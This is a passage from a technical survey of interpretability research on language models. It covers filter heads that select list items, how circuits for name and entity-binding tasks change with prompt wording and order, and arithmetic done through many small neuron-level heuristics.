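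The fruit query seems to contain a test for fruit rather than a particular answer such as "Cherry". A query containing "Cherry" could also select "Peach", because a peach resembles a cherry more than a scooter does. To check for this, Sen Sharma and colleagues took queries from prompts that asked for a fruit but listed none, and causality was still 0.80.

They also tested whether the keys supply the information about each item. After patching in the fruit query, they swapped the key for "Peach" with the key for an unrelated item, such as "Watch". The model picked the unrelated item in 78% of trials. This is good evidence that the query carries the description and the keys carry the properties of the items.

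Queries can be combined. Adding the query for "fruit" to the query for "vehicle" and patching the sum into a third prompt made the model pick, in 65% of trials, the one item that fitted either description.

Function vector heads and concept induction heads don't pick the list items that fit a description. In groups of 79, they scored 0.002 and 0.080 for causality, respectively, and induction heads scored 0.00. Only seven filter heads were also among the top 79 function vector heads.

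It is less clear what filter heads write. When Sen Sharma and colleagues patched the heads' outputs instead of their queries, the logits rose for both the selected item and the item at the same position in the new list. The heads may write the item, its position or both.

### From fruit to actors, landmarks and rhymes

The mask was trained to produce this effect with types of object, so a high score on objects is partly expected. Other kinds of description are a better test of the same heads. Sen Sharma and colleagues tried questions about which person is an actor, who comes from China, which landmark is in Peru, and which word rhymes with "glue". They also repeated the whole procedure, including a new search for heads, in Gemma-27B, a Google model.

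| What the question is about | Llama-70B | Llama-70B with a hint | Gemma-27B | Gemma-27B with a hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of object | 0.863 | – | 0.824 | – |
| Person's profession | 0.836 | – | 0.770 | – |
| Landmark's country | 0.576 | 0.670 | 0.410 | 0.455 |
| Person's nationality | 0.504 | 0.625 | 0.305 | 0.404 |
| Rhyme | 0.041 | – | 0.018 | 0.037 |

Professions work nearly as well as objects, although finding an actor and finding a fruit share little beyond the form of the question. Landmarks and nationalities work less well. Llama-70B answers at least 99% of these questions correctly without intervention, so a lack of facts doesn't explain the difference.

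The hints suggest a reason. A hint is a line before the list, such as an instruction to recall the nationality of these people. Without it, the model processes "Jet Li" before anything in the prompt has made nationality relevant, and the key can only carry what earlier layers have already put into the vector. The hint raised causality by 9 to 12 points in Llama-70B, but it also gives the model part of the question in advance, which matters a great deal.

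The patch almost never works with rhymes. The attention patterns also break down for questions about alphabetical order or the number of letters in a word. The heads apparently select items by meaning, and the model must answer questions about sound and spelling in some other way.

Filter heads also exist in smaller models of the same two families. Causality was 0.826 for objects and 0.756 for professions in Llama-8B, and 0.856 and 0.828 in Gemma-9B. Transfer to other tasks was somewhat weaker than in the larger models. Sen Sharma and colleagues suspect that heads in a small model have to perform more functions at once, which mixes the description with other information.

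### Other languages, layouts and tasks

A query from an English prompt also works on a list in another language. Causality stayed high in Llama-70B, and in Gemma-27B it was between 0.760 and 0.852 for every pairing of English, Spanish, French, Hindi and Thai. The best result came from moving English queries into Thai prompts. Changing the list from a single line to bullet points made almost no difference (0.799 to 0.826 in Gemma). Causality in Llama-70B also stayed close to 0.8 on longer lists with seven wrong items.

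However, the prompts all had the same basic structure of a list, a question and a cue for the answer. Sen Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that such consistent templates may have favoured one way of solving the problem.

They also varied what the model had to do with the selected items, using six tasks, and searched for heads separately in each one. They then ablated those heads in Llama-70B by letting the last token attend only to the beginning-of-text token, and compared the result with ablating random heads. The model got every test question right before ablation.

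| Task | Example | Heads found | Accuracy without them | Accuracy without random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Select one | Find the fruit | 79 | 22.5% | 99.6% |
| Select one, multiple choice | Give the letter of the item of clothing | 45 | 0.4% | 100% |
| Select first | What is the first building? | 81 | 13.1% | 97.3% |
| Select last | What is the last animal? | 145 | 9.2% | 99.4% |
| Count | How many vehicles are there? | 64 | 89.8% | 99.2% |
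| Check existence | Is there a kitchen appliance? | 21 | 98.6% | 99.2% |

The model clearly relies on these heads for the four selection tasks. But the multiple-choice score is suspiciously low, since guessing among six options would give about 17%. The ablation may therefore have damaged something besides the choice of item, such as the format of the answer.

Heads found with one selection task mostly worked on the others, with causality of at least 0.7, although the multiple-choice heads did less well. Heads found with selection tasks did not work for counting, but heads found with the counting task worked to some extent for selection. This suggests that counting uses some of the same heads plus others that nobody has identified. Heads found with the task of checking whether an item exists had little effect even on that task.

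Reusing a query across tasks is a stricter test than reusing the heads. If a query from "find the fruit" is inserted while the model processes a prompt asking for the number of vehicles, the model should return the number of fruits. Results for queries were generally only slightly lower than those for heads. The exceptions were queries from tasks that find the first or last match, which transferred poorly to other tasks. Those queries may mix the description ("animal") with the instruction ("last").

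### When the question comes first

All these results come from prompts that put the question after the list. If the question comes first, patching the filter heads' queries has almost no effect on the answer. Causality falls to nearly zero in Llama-70B and to 0.055 in Gemma-27B.

Llama-70B answers 99.3% of the questions correctly in either order, so its accuracy doesn't reveal this change. A researcher who tested new subjects, languages and layouts but always put the question last would have seen the heads succeed nearly everywhere. The description in the query carries over to all that content, but whether the model depends on it is determined by whether the question comes first or last.

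Order can matter so much because tokens cannot attend to later ones, a rule called *causal attention*. *Lost in the Prompt Order* (2026) reports an example from multiple-choice questions about a passage of text. Models scored more than 14 percentage points higher when the passage came before the question and options than when it came after, because the options cannot attend to a passage that follows them. In the filtering task, likewise, the items can attend to the question only if it comes first.

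When the description comes first, the model can check each item as it reads it. If the prompt asks for a fruit, the model can add a mark to the vector for the token "Peach" when it reaches that token. At the end of the prompt, it only has to find the marked item. Sen Sharma and colleagues compare this to *eager evaluation* in programming, where a program computes a result as soon as it can. Using the filter heads at the end is like *lazy evaluation*, where a program computes a result only when it is needed.

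To test this, Sen Sharma and colleagues replaced the vectors for every item with vectors for the same words from neutral text, which should remove any marks but keep the words' meanings. Accuracy fell to 46.1% when the question came first, but only to 96.1% when it came last. The small drop in the second case also shows that the filter heads can work with item vectors that contain almost no context from the prompt.

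In another experiment, the researchers moved the mark to a different item. An example is a question-first prompt that asks for the vehicle in a list of a watch, a peach, a truck, a monkey and a knife. The researchers replaced the vectors for "Monkey" with vectors from a prompt that asked for an animal, where "Monkey" would have the mark. They replaced the other items' vectors with ones from prompts where those items were wrong answers. They also overwrote the vectors at the end of the prompt, one layer at a time, with vectors from a prompt that asked a different question about the same list. When they overwrote the vectors in an early layer, the model consistently chose the monkey, which was the answer to neither question. When they did so in a late layer, it chose the other question's answer.

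Moving the marks had almost no effect when the question came last. Causal attention nearly guarantees this, because an item's vector cannot contain information about a question that follows it. The result is still a useful check that replacing the vectors doesn't disrupt the model in general.

The filter heads don't switch off entirely in question-first prompts. Accuracy of 46.1% without the marks is well above guessing, so the model has some other way to find the answer. Gemma-27B's scores for moving queries between the two kinds of prompt give a rough idea of what changes:

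| Source of the query | Causality when patched into a question-last prompt | Causality when patched into a question-first prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Question-last prompt | 0.824 | 0.412 |
| Question-first prompt | 0.190 | 0.055 |

Queries from question-first prompts do poorly even in prompts where the filter heads normally control the answer, so these queries probably carry much less of the description. A good query from a question-last prompt succeeds only half as often when it competes with marks already on the items. Both problems seem to contribute to the weak result in the bottom right corner.

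There is some evidence against such a sharp division. A post on the forum LessWrong, *correct answer features cannot explain multiple choice*, examined three Llama models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. Each answered a different kind of multiple-choice question with over 90% accuracy, whether the question or the options came first. The heads that contributed most directly to the correct answer were nearly the same in both orders. A model cannot mark the correct option before it has read the question, so the author concluded that such marks are unlikely to be the main mechanism in either order.

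However, the comparison covers only direct contributions to the output. According to the post, a mechanism that uses marks could act indirectly or work through the same heads. Lazy and eager filtering could both end with the same late heads writing out the chosen letter, so a list of those heads wouldn't show how the model made the choice. The patching experiments are better evidence on that point, because changing the marks changed the answer.

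Whether the question comes before or after the image also matters in a model that answers questions about pictures. *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026) tested Qwen3-VL-8B on 250 pairs of yes/no questions, and blocked the answer position from attending to either the question or the image. With the question last, blocking the question lowered accuracy by 5.6 points. With the question first, blocking the question made no difference, but blocking the image lowered accuracy by 9.6 points. One would expect this if the model had already stored what the question asked for in the image's vectors, although the paper did not test for marks like those in the lists.

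## Circuits for names and objects that change with the prompt

Moving the question from the end of a prompt to the beginning changes how Llama-70B picks an item from a list, although its answers are equally accurate. Researchers have found similar changes in two tasks they thought they understood fairly well. One is indirect object identification, where a model should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". The other is entity binding, where a prompt states which object is in which box and then asks about one of the boxes.

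### The original account of the name circuit

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied the name task in GPT-2 Small. They wrote 15 templates and filled them with random names, places and objects. The model gave the correct name a higher score than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. They proposed that it follows a simple algorithm:

1. Find all the names so far (Mary, John, John).
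2. Remove any name that occurs more than once (John).
3. Output the name that remains (Mary).

In their account, the model does this mainly with attention heads. At the second "John", *duplicate token heads* attend to the first "John" and record that the name has already appeared. At the end of the prompt, *S-inhibition heads* (S stands for the subject, John) use this record to change the queries of the *name mover heads* so that they attend less to "John". The name mover heads therefore attend mostly to "Mary" and copy it to the output.

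The full circuit has 26 heads in seven groups. Wang and colleagues used the weights of the three name movers to check what they write, much as others later did for successor heads. The input name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The other groups include induction heads that help detect the repetition, backup heads that take over when the name movers are removed, and two negative heads, one of which is the copy suppression head L10H7.

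To test the circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every other head with its average over prompts that contained three unrelated names. They calculated a separate average for each template to preserve grammatical information. The heads outside the circuit could therefore still supply any information that stays the same within a template, so the test couldn't show whether the circuit works without it. Wang and colleagues also left all the MLP layers intact, and the model can't do the task if every MLP layer after the first is removed. They acknowledged that gaps remained and that the circuit failed the hardest of their tests.

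### When both names repeat

The three-step algorithm fails if a sentence about Mary making a phone call comes between the two halves of the prompt. Both names then occur twice, so the second step removes them both and leaves no name to output.

Rai and colleagues included prompts like this in their transfer tests. GPT-2 Small answered 68.4% of them correctly, compared with about 99% of ordinary prompts. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct were almost always right.

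In GPT-2 Small, the circuit that Rai and colleagues found with ordinary two-name prompts worked about as well on these prompts as a circuit found with the new prompts, with faithfulness scores of 0.61 and 0.56 respectively. Neither score is high, but the components still work on prompts where the description of them fails. One possible reason is that the S-inhibition heads attend to the last "John", just before the verb. They may mainly suppress the giver's name rather than every repeated name.

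### Ordinary prompts that break the circuit

uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, looked for the prompts on which the name circuit does worst, because a good average can hide severe failures. They combined 1,000 name prompts with 1,000 corrupted prompts, which gave a million pairs. For each pair, they ran the model on the name prompt but replaced every signal outside the circuit with the one from the corrupted prompt. They then measured the KL divergence between the circuit's predictions and those of the intact model.

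The average divergence was 5.15 and the highest was 14.64. The highest came from an ordinary-looking prompt, "Then, Tiffany and Sean went to the house. Sean gave a basketball to". The intact model strongly favours "Tiffany", but the circuit's top three tokens were "them", "the" and "Daniel", a name from the corrupted prompt. Wang and colleagues' main measure compares only the scores of the two names in the prompt, so it would not show that "them" scored higher than both.

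Six of the ten worst pairs involve a kiss or a necklace, and uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suspect that some components outside the circuit become active when the gift is romantic. But the other four involve a basketball, and the dataset has only eight objects. In all ten pairs, a man gives something to a woman, while the corrupted prompt contains only men's names, so the missing components might carry information about gender rather than romance.

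This test was harsher than the original because the corrupted prompt could mention a different place and object. When uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso matched the places and objects, the average divergence fell, but the worst case was still more than 15 standard deviations above the average. On the worst prompts, the circuit either repeated the giver's name or produced a name from the corrupted prompt.

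They also tested a published circuit in GPT-2 Small for the year task, where the model must complete a date range with a later year. This circuit held up much better. Its highest divergence was 5.31, and its top answer matched the model's even in the ten worst cases. Those cases started from late years such as 1694, which leave few valid answers, and used corrupted prompts with years ending in 01, which allow nearly any answer, so a large divergence is unsurprising. However, all the year prompts followed one sentence template, so the circuit may still depend on the wording.

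### Name order in GPT-2, wording in Pythia

The studies so far looked for one circuit that covers many prompts. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, traced a separate circuit for each prompt. Their method starts from the score that decides how much a head at position *i* attends to position *j*. They split the head's QK matrix into simple parts, using a standard technique called singular value decomposition, so that the score becomes

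$$\sum_r (x_i \cdot u_r)\,\sigma_r\,(v_r \cdot x_j)$$

where $x_i$ and $x_j$ are the vectors at the two positions. Each pair of directions $u_r$ and $v_r$ acts as a channel with strength $\sigma_r$. Because the residual stream is a sum, it is possible to calculate how much each earlier component contributes through each channel. Franco and colleagues remove the largest contributions one by one until the head no longer attends to position *j*. They treat the contributions they removed as the signals that caused the attention, and then trace the heads that sent those signals in the same way.

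They applied this to prompts with two name orders and 15 wordings. The name the model should output comes first in "Mary and John went to the store, John gave" and second in "John and Mary went to the store, John gave". In GPT-2 Small, the circuits formed two clean groups, one for each name order, and wording made no clear difference within the groups. In Pythia-160M, they formed many small groups that mostly corresponded to the wording. Studying only GPT-2 would therefore give a poor idea of which prompt changes matter in Pythia.

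One of the original name movers, head 9.9, appears in GPT-2's circuits for both name orders but receives very different signals in each. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads add a signal to "Kelly" that seems to mark the second item of a pair. Another head writes a matching signal at the end of the prompt, and head 9.9 then attends to "Kelly". This method can't find the right name when that name comes first, and in those prompts head 9.9 receives more general signals about parallel or repeated structure.

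Picking the second item of a pair is quite different from removing the name that repeats. But a language model wrote the labels for the signals, after reading passages where each signal was strong. Only 63% of the signals in GPT-2 Small and 50% in Pythia-160M had labels that fitted those passages significantly better than random ones. Franco and colleagues consider the labels suggestive. Their method also can't trace what causes an MLP layer to send a signal.

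Rai and colleagues tested whether circuits found in GPT-2 Small with one name order also work on the other. A circuit found with the correct name second had a faithfulness of 0.55 on prompts with the correct name first, close to the 0.59 of the circuit found with those prompts. The circuit found with the correct name first scored only 0.52 on prompts with the correct name second, compared with 0.85 for the circuit found with those prompts. One circuit can therefore work fairly well for both orders, even if its connections carry different signals in each.

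Franco and colleagues also translated the prompts into Spanish, French and Portuguese and ran them on mGPT, a multilingual model. The circuits grouped first by name order, then by language. More closely related languages had more similar circuits, although four languages give only six pairs to compare.

### Finding the right box

Entity binding has a similar history. Given "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie", a model must track which person goes with which food to answer "Who loves pie?" *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2024) found that models add matching vectors, called binding IDs, to words that belong together. These vectors often transferred between tasks. A 2023 workshop version of the paper described binding IDs as "a general mechanism" and reported them in every sufficiently large model in the Pythia and LLaMA families.

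Later researchers explained the retrieval step by position. On this account, the model works out that "pie" is in the second clause and then retrieves the person from the second clause. The strongest evidence came from prompts with only two or three clauses. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, used prompts with up to 20 groups of linked words and found that models combine three ways of retrieving the answer:

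- *positional*: go to the clause in a certain position;
- *lexical*: find the clause that contains the word in the question;
- *reflexive*: follow a pointer that leads directly to the answer word.

The reflexive mechanism is useful because tokens can't attend to later ones. In "Tim loves tea", the vector at "Tim" can't contain any information about "tea", so a model that has to answer "Who loves tea?" can't search for a person whose vector contains that information. It can instead find "tea", pick up a pointer to "Tim" there, and use the pointer to retrieve the name.

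To tell the three apart, Gur-Arieh and colleagues designed pairs of prompts for which each mechanism predicts a different answer. In one example, the original prompt is "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, and Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?" The other is "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, and Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?" They copied the vector at the last token of the other prompt into the model's run on the original.

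| What the copied vector mainly carries | Predicted answer |
|---|---|
| The position of the clause (second) | jam |
| The word in the question ("Ann") | ale |
| A pointer to the answer ("pie") | pie |
| None of these | tea |

The third row is ambiguous because "pie" is also the right answer to the other prompt, and the vector might already contain it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues confirmed in a separate experiment that models use such a pointer.

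With 20 groups in the prompt, position largely determined Gemma-2-2B's answers when the copied vector pointed to the beginning or end of the list. When it pointed to the middle, position accounted for only about 20% of answers, and the lexical and reflexive mechanisms mattered much more. Most answers that matched none of the three mechanisms came from groups near the predicted position. The positional signal therefore seems to be present but less precise in the middle of the list.

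Gur-Arieh and colleagues found the same pattern in nine models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They ran two of their ten tasks on all nine models and the other eight on two models. A formula that combines the three mechanisms predicted the models' next-token probabilities with 95% agreement, and it also worked on much longer prompts with other text between the groups. The position-based account was too simple, but one that includes how the mixture of mechanisms changes along the list may hold reasonably well across inputs.

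### Four tasks in 32 variants

Rai and colleagues tested both of these tasks, along with addition and the copying of repeated sequences. Of their 32 variants, 7 were for names, 17 for boxes, 5 for addition and 3 for copying. Some name prompts had three people, used the passive voice, or replaced "Mary" and "John" with "Person X" and "Person Y". The box prompts varied in the number of boxes, the box queried, the punctuation, and whether the boxes had letters or colours.

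For each variant, they used 600 prompts to find a circuit with 5% of the model's connections, and tested it on 200 others. They compared only variants that differ in one respect. If $C_i$ is the circuit for variant *i* and $D_j$ is the set of test prompts for variant *j*, the transfer from *i* to *j* fails when

$$f(C_j, D_j) - f(C_i, D_j) > \max(\epsilon_i, \epsilon_j)$$

where *f* is faithfulness and each ε estimates how much a variant's score could change by chance. The median ε was 5.6 percentage points.

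| Task | Models tested | Both circuits transfer | Only one transfers | Neither transfers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 3 | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Boxes | 2 | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Copying | 3 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 3 | 43 | 86 | 7 |

The totals mostly reflect the box task, which supplies 101 of the 136 pairs. In most of those pairs, only one circuit transfers. This could mean that one mechanism includes the other or that the two partly overlap.

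A one-way transfer can also mean that the search found a poor circuit. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the circuit for lists of three boxes had a faithfulness of only 0.41 on its own prompts, while the circuit for lists of eight scored 1.55 on those same prompts. This pair counts as a one-way transfer, but the result may be due more to the weak circuit than to how the model handles short and long lists.

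The biggest differences came from changing which box the question was about. On questions about the eighth box, Qwen2.5's circuit for the eighth box scored 0.93 and its circuit for the first box scored 0.27. The eighth-box circuit did well on questions about the first box, so the transfer again worked in only one direction. The paper's main text gives the first-box circuit a score of 0.93 on questions about the first box, but the full results give 0.80.

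The seven pairs in which neither circuit transfers are better evidence of separate mechanisms, and Rai and colleagues rely on them most. In all three models, the circuits for "Mary" and "Person X" failed on each other's prompts. In Llama, the circuits for prompts with three people and for prompts where both names repeat also failed on each other's prompts. The other three pairs involve the last of eight boxes.

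These failures vary a lot in size. GPT-2's circuits for names and letters fell short by 27.0 and 12.7 points on each other's prompts, well above the threshold of 4.0. But Qwen2.5's circuit for the eighth box fell short by only 5.9 points on questions about the fourth, just above a threshold of 5.3. Two of the three box failures are in Qwen2.5, between the middle and the end of the list, where Gur-Arieh and colleagues would expect different mixtures of mechanisms. The third is in Llama, between the first and last boxes, and fits that expectation less well because position should dominate at both ends.

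Addition looks more uniform than the table suggests. The two one-way results fall short by only about 3 points, which counts as failure because addition scores hardly vary by chance. However, all five addition variants were tested on only one model, because GPT-2 Small got every sum wrong and Qwen2.5 splits most of the numbers into several tokens. The variants changed the phrasing or added a third number, but did not test other differences, such as small numbers versus large ones.

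The perfect result for copying also comes from a narrow test. Its nine pairs are three pairs of variants, each tested in three models, and the variants differ only in how much earlier text the model has to match before it can copy the next token. With so few variants, the table can't establish that copying and addition depend less on the prompt than the other tasks do.

### Circuits that combine two mechanisms

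Rai and colleagues also examined the circuit they had found in Llama from a mixture of sums and box questions. The search had mostly combined the circuits already found for the two tasks separately. Of the connections in the mixed circuit, 15% had appeared only in the circuit for sums, 55% only in the circuit for boxes, and 28% in both, while 2% were new.

GPT-2 Small is an even clearer example. Its copying circuit scored −0.47 on the name task, worse than no circuit at all. A circuit found from an equal mix of copying and name prompts scored 0.63 on both tasks.

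This doesn't always happen. When Rai and colleagues switched to a less precise search method, the circuit they found from sums and boxes scored 0.71 on sums but only 0.08 on boxes.

Rai and colleagues propose sorting prompts before searching for circuits, to keep mechanisms apart. They estimated which connections matter most for each prompt and grouped prompts with similar results. This separated the different tasks perfectly and did fairly well on the seven pairs of variants in which neither circuit transfers. For the other pairs, the groups were not consistently more informative than random ones, so the method seems to miss subtler differences.

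### Different circuits, possibly the same computation

Wu, Tonin and Cevher report more pessimistic results in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (June 2026). They took 1,000 prompts for a single task, written in several templates, and found the important connections separately for each prompt. For subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 Small, the templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between them. Circuits also changed with the template in the name and year tasks, and in Pythia-160M.

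They argue that it may be impossible to find a complete circuit for a task, because people can phrase a task in endless ways. If so, anyone who edits a circuit to change a model's behaviour could not predict the effect on a new phrasing. Wu and colleagues tested whether training a model to use fewer connections would push it towards a single circuit for all templates, but found no strong evidence that it did.

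Different circuits may still do the same computation, as Makou and colleagues found when they compared circuits for copying common and rare tokens. The transfer tests give some support to this. On a scale from 0 to 1, the median overlap between two circuits was 0.54 when both transferred, 0.55 when only one did, and 0.45 when neither did. Even circuits from two halves of the same set of prompts overlapped by only 0.58. Overlap therefore doesn't reliably predict whether a circuit will work on another kind of prompt. The near-zero overlap between Wu and colleagues' two groups is harder to attribute to noise, since the circuits within each group were similar, but it doesn't establish that the groups compute different things.

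Failed transfers are better evidence, because they show that the model needs connections that the other circuit lacks. But those connections could belong to different heads that carry out the same steps. Conversely, a circuit can transfer well while its connections carry different signals, as GPT-2's circuits for the two name orders seem to do. Makou and colleagues acknowledge that their tests can't detect specialisation among the features inside a component.

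The evidence that a model uses different computations for different prompts is strongest in entity binding, because Gur-Arieh and colleagues designed prompts for which each mechanism would produce a different answer. Nobody has reported an equivalent test for the two name orders in GPT-2. Franco and colleagues found that removing the signals they had traced often affected the model's performance on the name task. The model evidently uses those signals, but they could be part of one algorithm that it carries out in two ways.

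## Arithmetic by many partial rules

Models combine three mechanisms to find the right box, but they seem to do simple arithmetic by combining thousands of much smaller ones. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) found that single neurons respond to simple patterns in a problem, such as an answer between 150 and 180, and that the model produces the right answer because many of these neurons make it more likely. They call this a "bag of heuristics". A heuristic here is a partial rule that gives the right answer for only some of a task's inputs.

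### One subtraction as overlapping votes

Nikankin and colleagues studied Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J on short problems such as "226 - 68 =", with answers that fit into one token. They used activation patching to find the important components, pairing each problem with a random one such as "21 + 17 =".

In Llama 3 8B, a few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the last token. The MLP layers then build up the answer at that position, where a linear probe can read it from layer 16 onwards. Addition, subtraction and division need six heads each, while multiplication needs 20. Averaged over the four operations, the circuit has a faithfulness of 0.96.

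About 200 neurons in each of the later MLP layers, or 1.5%, are enough for high faithfulness, or 3,200 in total for each operation. One neuron in layer 24 is active for subtractions with answers between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Another is active when the two numbers are equal, and it raises the score of "0". A third raises the scores of answers with a 6 in the tens place, and a fourth is active when both numbers leave a remainder of 2 after division by 5.

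The table shows how three such rules could single out the answer to 226 − 68. The first is the layer-24 neuron's rule, and the other two are simplified versions of the digit patterns that Nikankin and colleagues describe.

| Rule | 148 | 157 | 158 | 168 | 258 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The answer is between 150 and 180 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The last digit is 8 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The tens digit is 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
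| Total votes | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

If each vote adds 1 to a number's logit, 158 is 2.7 times as likely as any number with two votes. If three neurons implement each rule, that ratio rises to 20. Without the tens rule, 158 would tie with 168 and 178.

A neuron can apply the first two rules without the exact answer. The rough sizes of 226 and 68 put their difference between 150 and 180, and its last digit depends only on the 6 and the 8. The tens rule is harder because the tens digit also depends on whether the units column has to borrow.

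### Removing the rules

To see how many neurons follow such rules, Nikankin and colleagues listed rules based on ranges, remainders and digit patterns, plus a few special cases. They compared the problems that activate each neuron most with the problems to which each rule applies, and counted the neuron as following the rule if at least 60% matched. By this standard, 91% of the important neurons in Llama 3 8B follow at least one rule. The standard is fairly easy to meet, since the list includes 249 remainder rules alone.

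Ablations provide better evidence. When Nikankin and colleagues removed all the neurons for one rule, accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, on problems to which the rule applies, and by less on other problems. They then selected neurons separately for each problem. Removing neurons whose rules fitted the problem lowered accuracy much more than removing the same number whose rules did not. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 fitting neurons per layer reduced accuracy to nearly zero in the finished model and at every earlier checkpoint they tested.

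These partial rules also help explain mistakes. On average, Llama 3 8B had more neurons whose rules fit the problem when it answered wrong than when it answered right. But when it answered wrong, those neurons together added slightly less to the score of the correct answer.

Nikankin and colleagues mostly analysed problems that the models answered correctly. This excludes few problems for Llama 3 8B, which gets 97% of additions and 96% of subtractions right. But Pythia-6.9B gets 30% of additions and 4% of subtractions right, so the bag of heuristics mostly describes how it handles the minority of problems it answers correctly.

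The ablation results are also consistent with a more orderly procedure, because that too could use different neurons for different numbers. In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) argue that models compute the units, tens and hundreds with separate groups of neurons. They tested this by swapping one group's activity between problems. The correct answer to 347 + 231 is 578, but when they gave the units group its activity from 261 + 512, which equals 773, the model answered 573.

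In Llama 3 8B, such swaps produced exactly the intended answer for 51% of additions when they targeted the units, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds. The rates were about half as high in Llama 3 70B. The groups are also large, and about 60% of the neurons in a layer of Llama 3 8B belonged to one of them. The main tests avoided carries, which make it hard to treat the columns separately, but Baeumel and colleagues report that Llama 3 8B handles carries with the same mechanisms.

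The two accounts are compatible. A neuron that favours answers with a 6 in the tens place follows a heuristic, and it could also belong to the tens group. The 28 shared addition neurons in Llama-3.1-8B also fall into groups, in their case by period. Many small rules can therefore be more systematic together than the word "bag" suggests.

### Greater-than in GPT-2 Small

Researchers had already seen small rules add up in an older model. In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) introduced the year task, in which GPT-2 Small has to complete a date range that starts in a year such as 1732. The model scored 81.7%, measured as the total probability it gave to valid years minus the total it gave to invalid ones.

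Several attention heads, including the successor head 9.1, carry the start year to the last token, and the MLPs in layers 8 to 11 turn it into higher scores for later years. The circuit still scored 72.7% when Hanna and colleagues gave the rest of the model a start year ending in 01, but the score fell to −36.6% when they gave that year to the circuit instead.

No single neuron can do this task, because each neuron's output vector is fixed and can't raise both every year above 32 after 1732 and every year above 60 after 1760. But when Hanna and colleagues added up the outputs of the ten most important of the 3,072 neurons in layer 10, the sum roughly computed greater-than.

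They also tested the circuit on other prompts. It recovered 98.8% of the model's performance on sentences where something "started in" one year and "ended in" another, and 88.9% on price ranges. On a list of increasing years it recovered only 67.8%, but adding one more MLP and two heads raised this to 90.3%.

The circuit works in several contexts, but the model doesn't always use it when it should, and sometimes uses it when it shouldn't. After "1732 is smaller than 17", the model uses a different set of components and repeats 32 instead of predicting a larger number. If a prompt gives the year in which something ended and leaves the starting year to be completed, the model still uses the circuit and predicts a later year.

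Hanna and colleagues place the mechanism between memorisation and generalisation. The attention heads might only be passing the start year to a lookup table in the MLPs that stores which years come after it. Even so, the model would need a fairly sophisticated way to find the right number in the prompt and look it up.

### Comparing 110 cm with 1.2 m

Heuristics are easier to detect when they conflict. In *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026) asked seven models from the Qwen3 and OLMo 3 families which of two lengths or masses is larger. If the numbers are $r_1$ and $r_2$ and the sizes of their units are $s_1$ and $s_2$, the answer depends on

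$$\text{margin} = (\log r_1 - \log r_2) + (\log s_1 - \log s_2)$$

The first quantity is larger if the margin is positive. For 110 cm and 1.2 m, in base-10 logarithms, the numbers contribute 1.96 and the units contribute −2. These sum to a margin of −0.04, so 1.2 m is slightly larger.

A model that added the two parts exactly would always be right. The models were accurate when the margin was large but made many mistakes when it was near zero. To find out why, Sasaki and colleagues fitted linear formulas, each using different information, to predict how strongly a model prefers one answer. The table shows how much of the variation in preferences some of these formulas explained for Qwen3-4B-Base on problems with metric lengths.

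| Information in the formula | All comparisons | Near ties |
|---|---|---|
| The true margin | 69% | 2% |
| Both lengths in the same unit | 69% | 4% |
| Exact differences between the numbers and between the units | 71% | 6% |
| Only which number is larger and which unit is larger | 82% | 76% |

When two quantities are nearly equal, the model's preferences depend mostly on two coarse cues, which number is larger and which unit is larger. In a comparison of 110 cm with 1.2 m, the number favours 110 cm and the unit favours 1.2 m, and the cues alone don't determine which quantity is larger. When both cues favour the same quantity, the heuristic always gives the right answer.

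Sasaki and colleagues also used distributed alignment search to patch in the difference between the numbers from one prompt and the difference between the units from another. Patching these differences changed the model's answers as predicted more reliably than patching the two lengths themselves. Because the predictions assumed that the model would add the two differences correctly, the experiment supports the claim that the model represents them separately, but the evidence that it combines them crudely comes from the fitted formulas. The models also had to answer immediately, so the results may not apply to models that write out a conversion first.

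### The same sum in digits and in words

In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tested whether 13 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters could work out "forty-four plus twenty-two" if they could work out 44 + 22. They wrote 2,000 addition and subtraction problems in digits and in English, Spanish and Italian words. The numbers had two or three digits, and half of the problems had three terms.

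| Format | Median accuracy | Average overlap with the digit circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | 87.4% | – |
| English words | 36.4% | 0.145 |
| Spanish words | 17.9% | 0.078 |
| Italian words | 6.8% | 0.069 |

To find each circuit, de Varda and colleagues compared a problem with a copy in which every plus had become a minus and every minus a plus. They estimated each neuron's importance with *attribution patching*, a fast approximation to activation patching:

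$$\text{attribution}_i = (a_i - a_i')\,\frac{\partial M}{\partial a_i}$$

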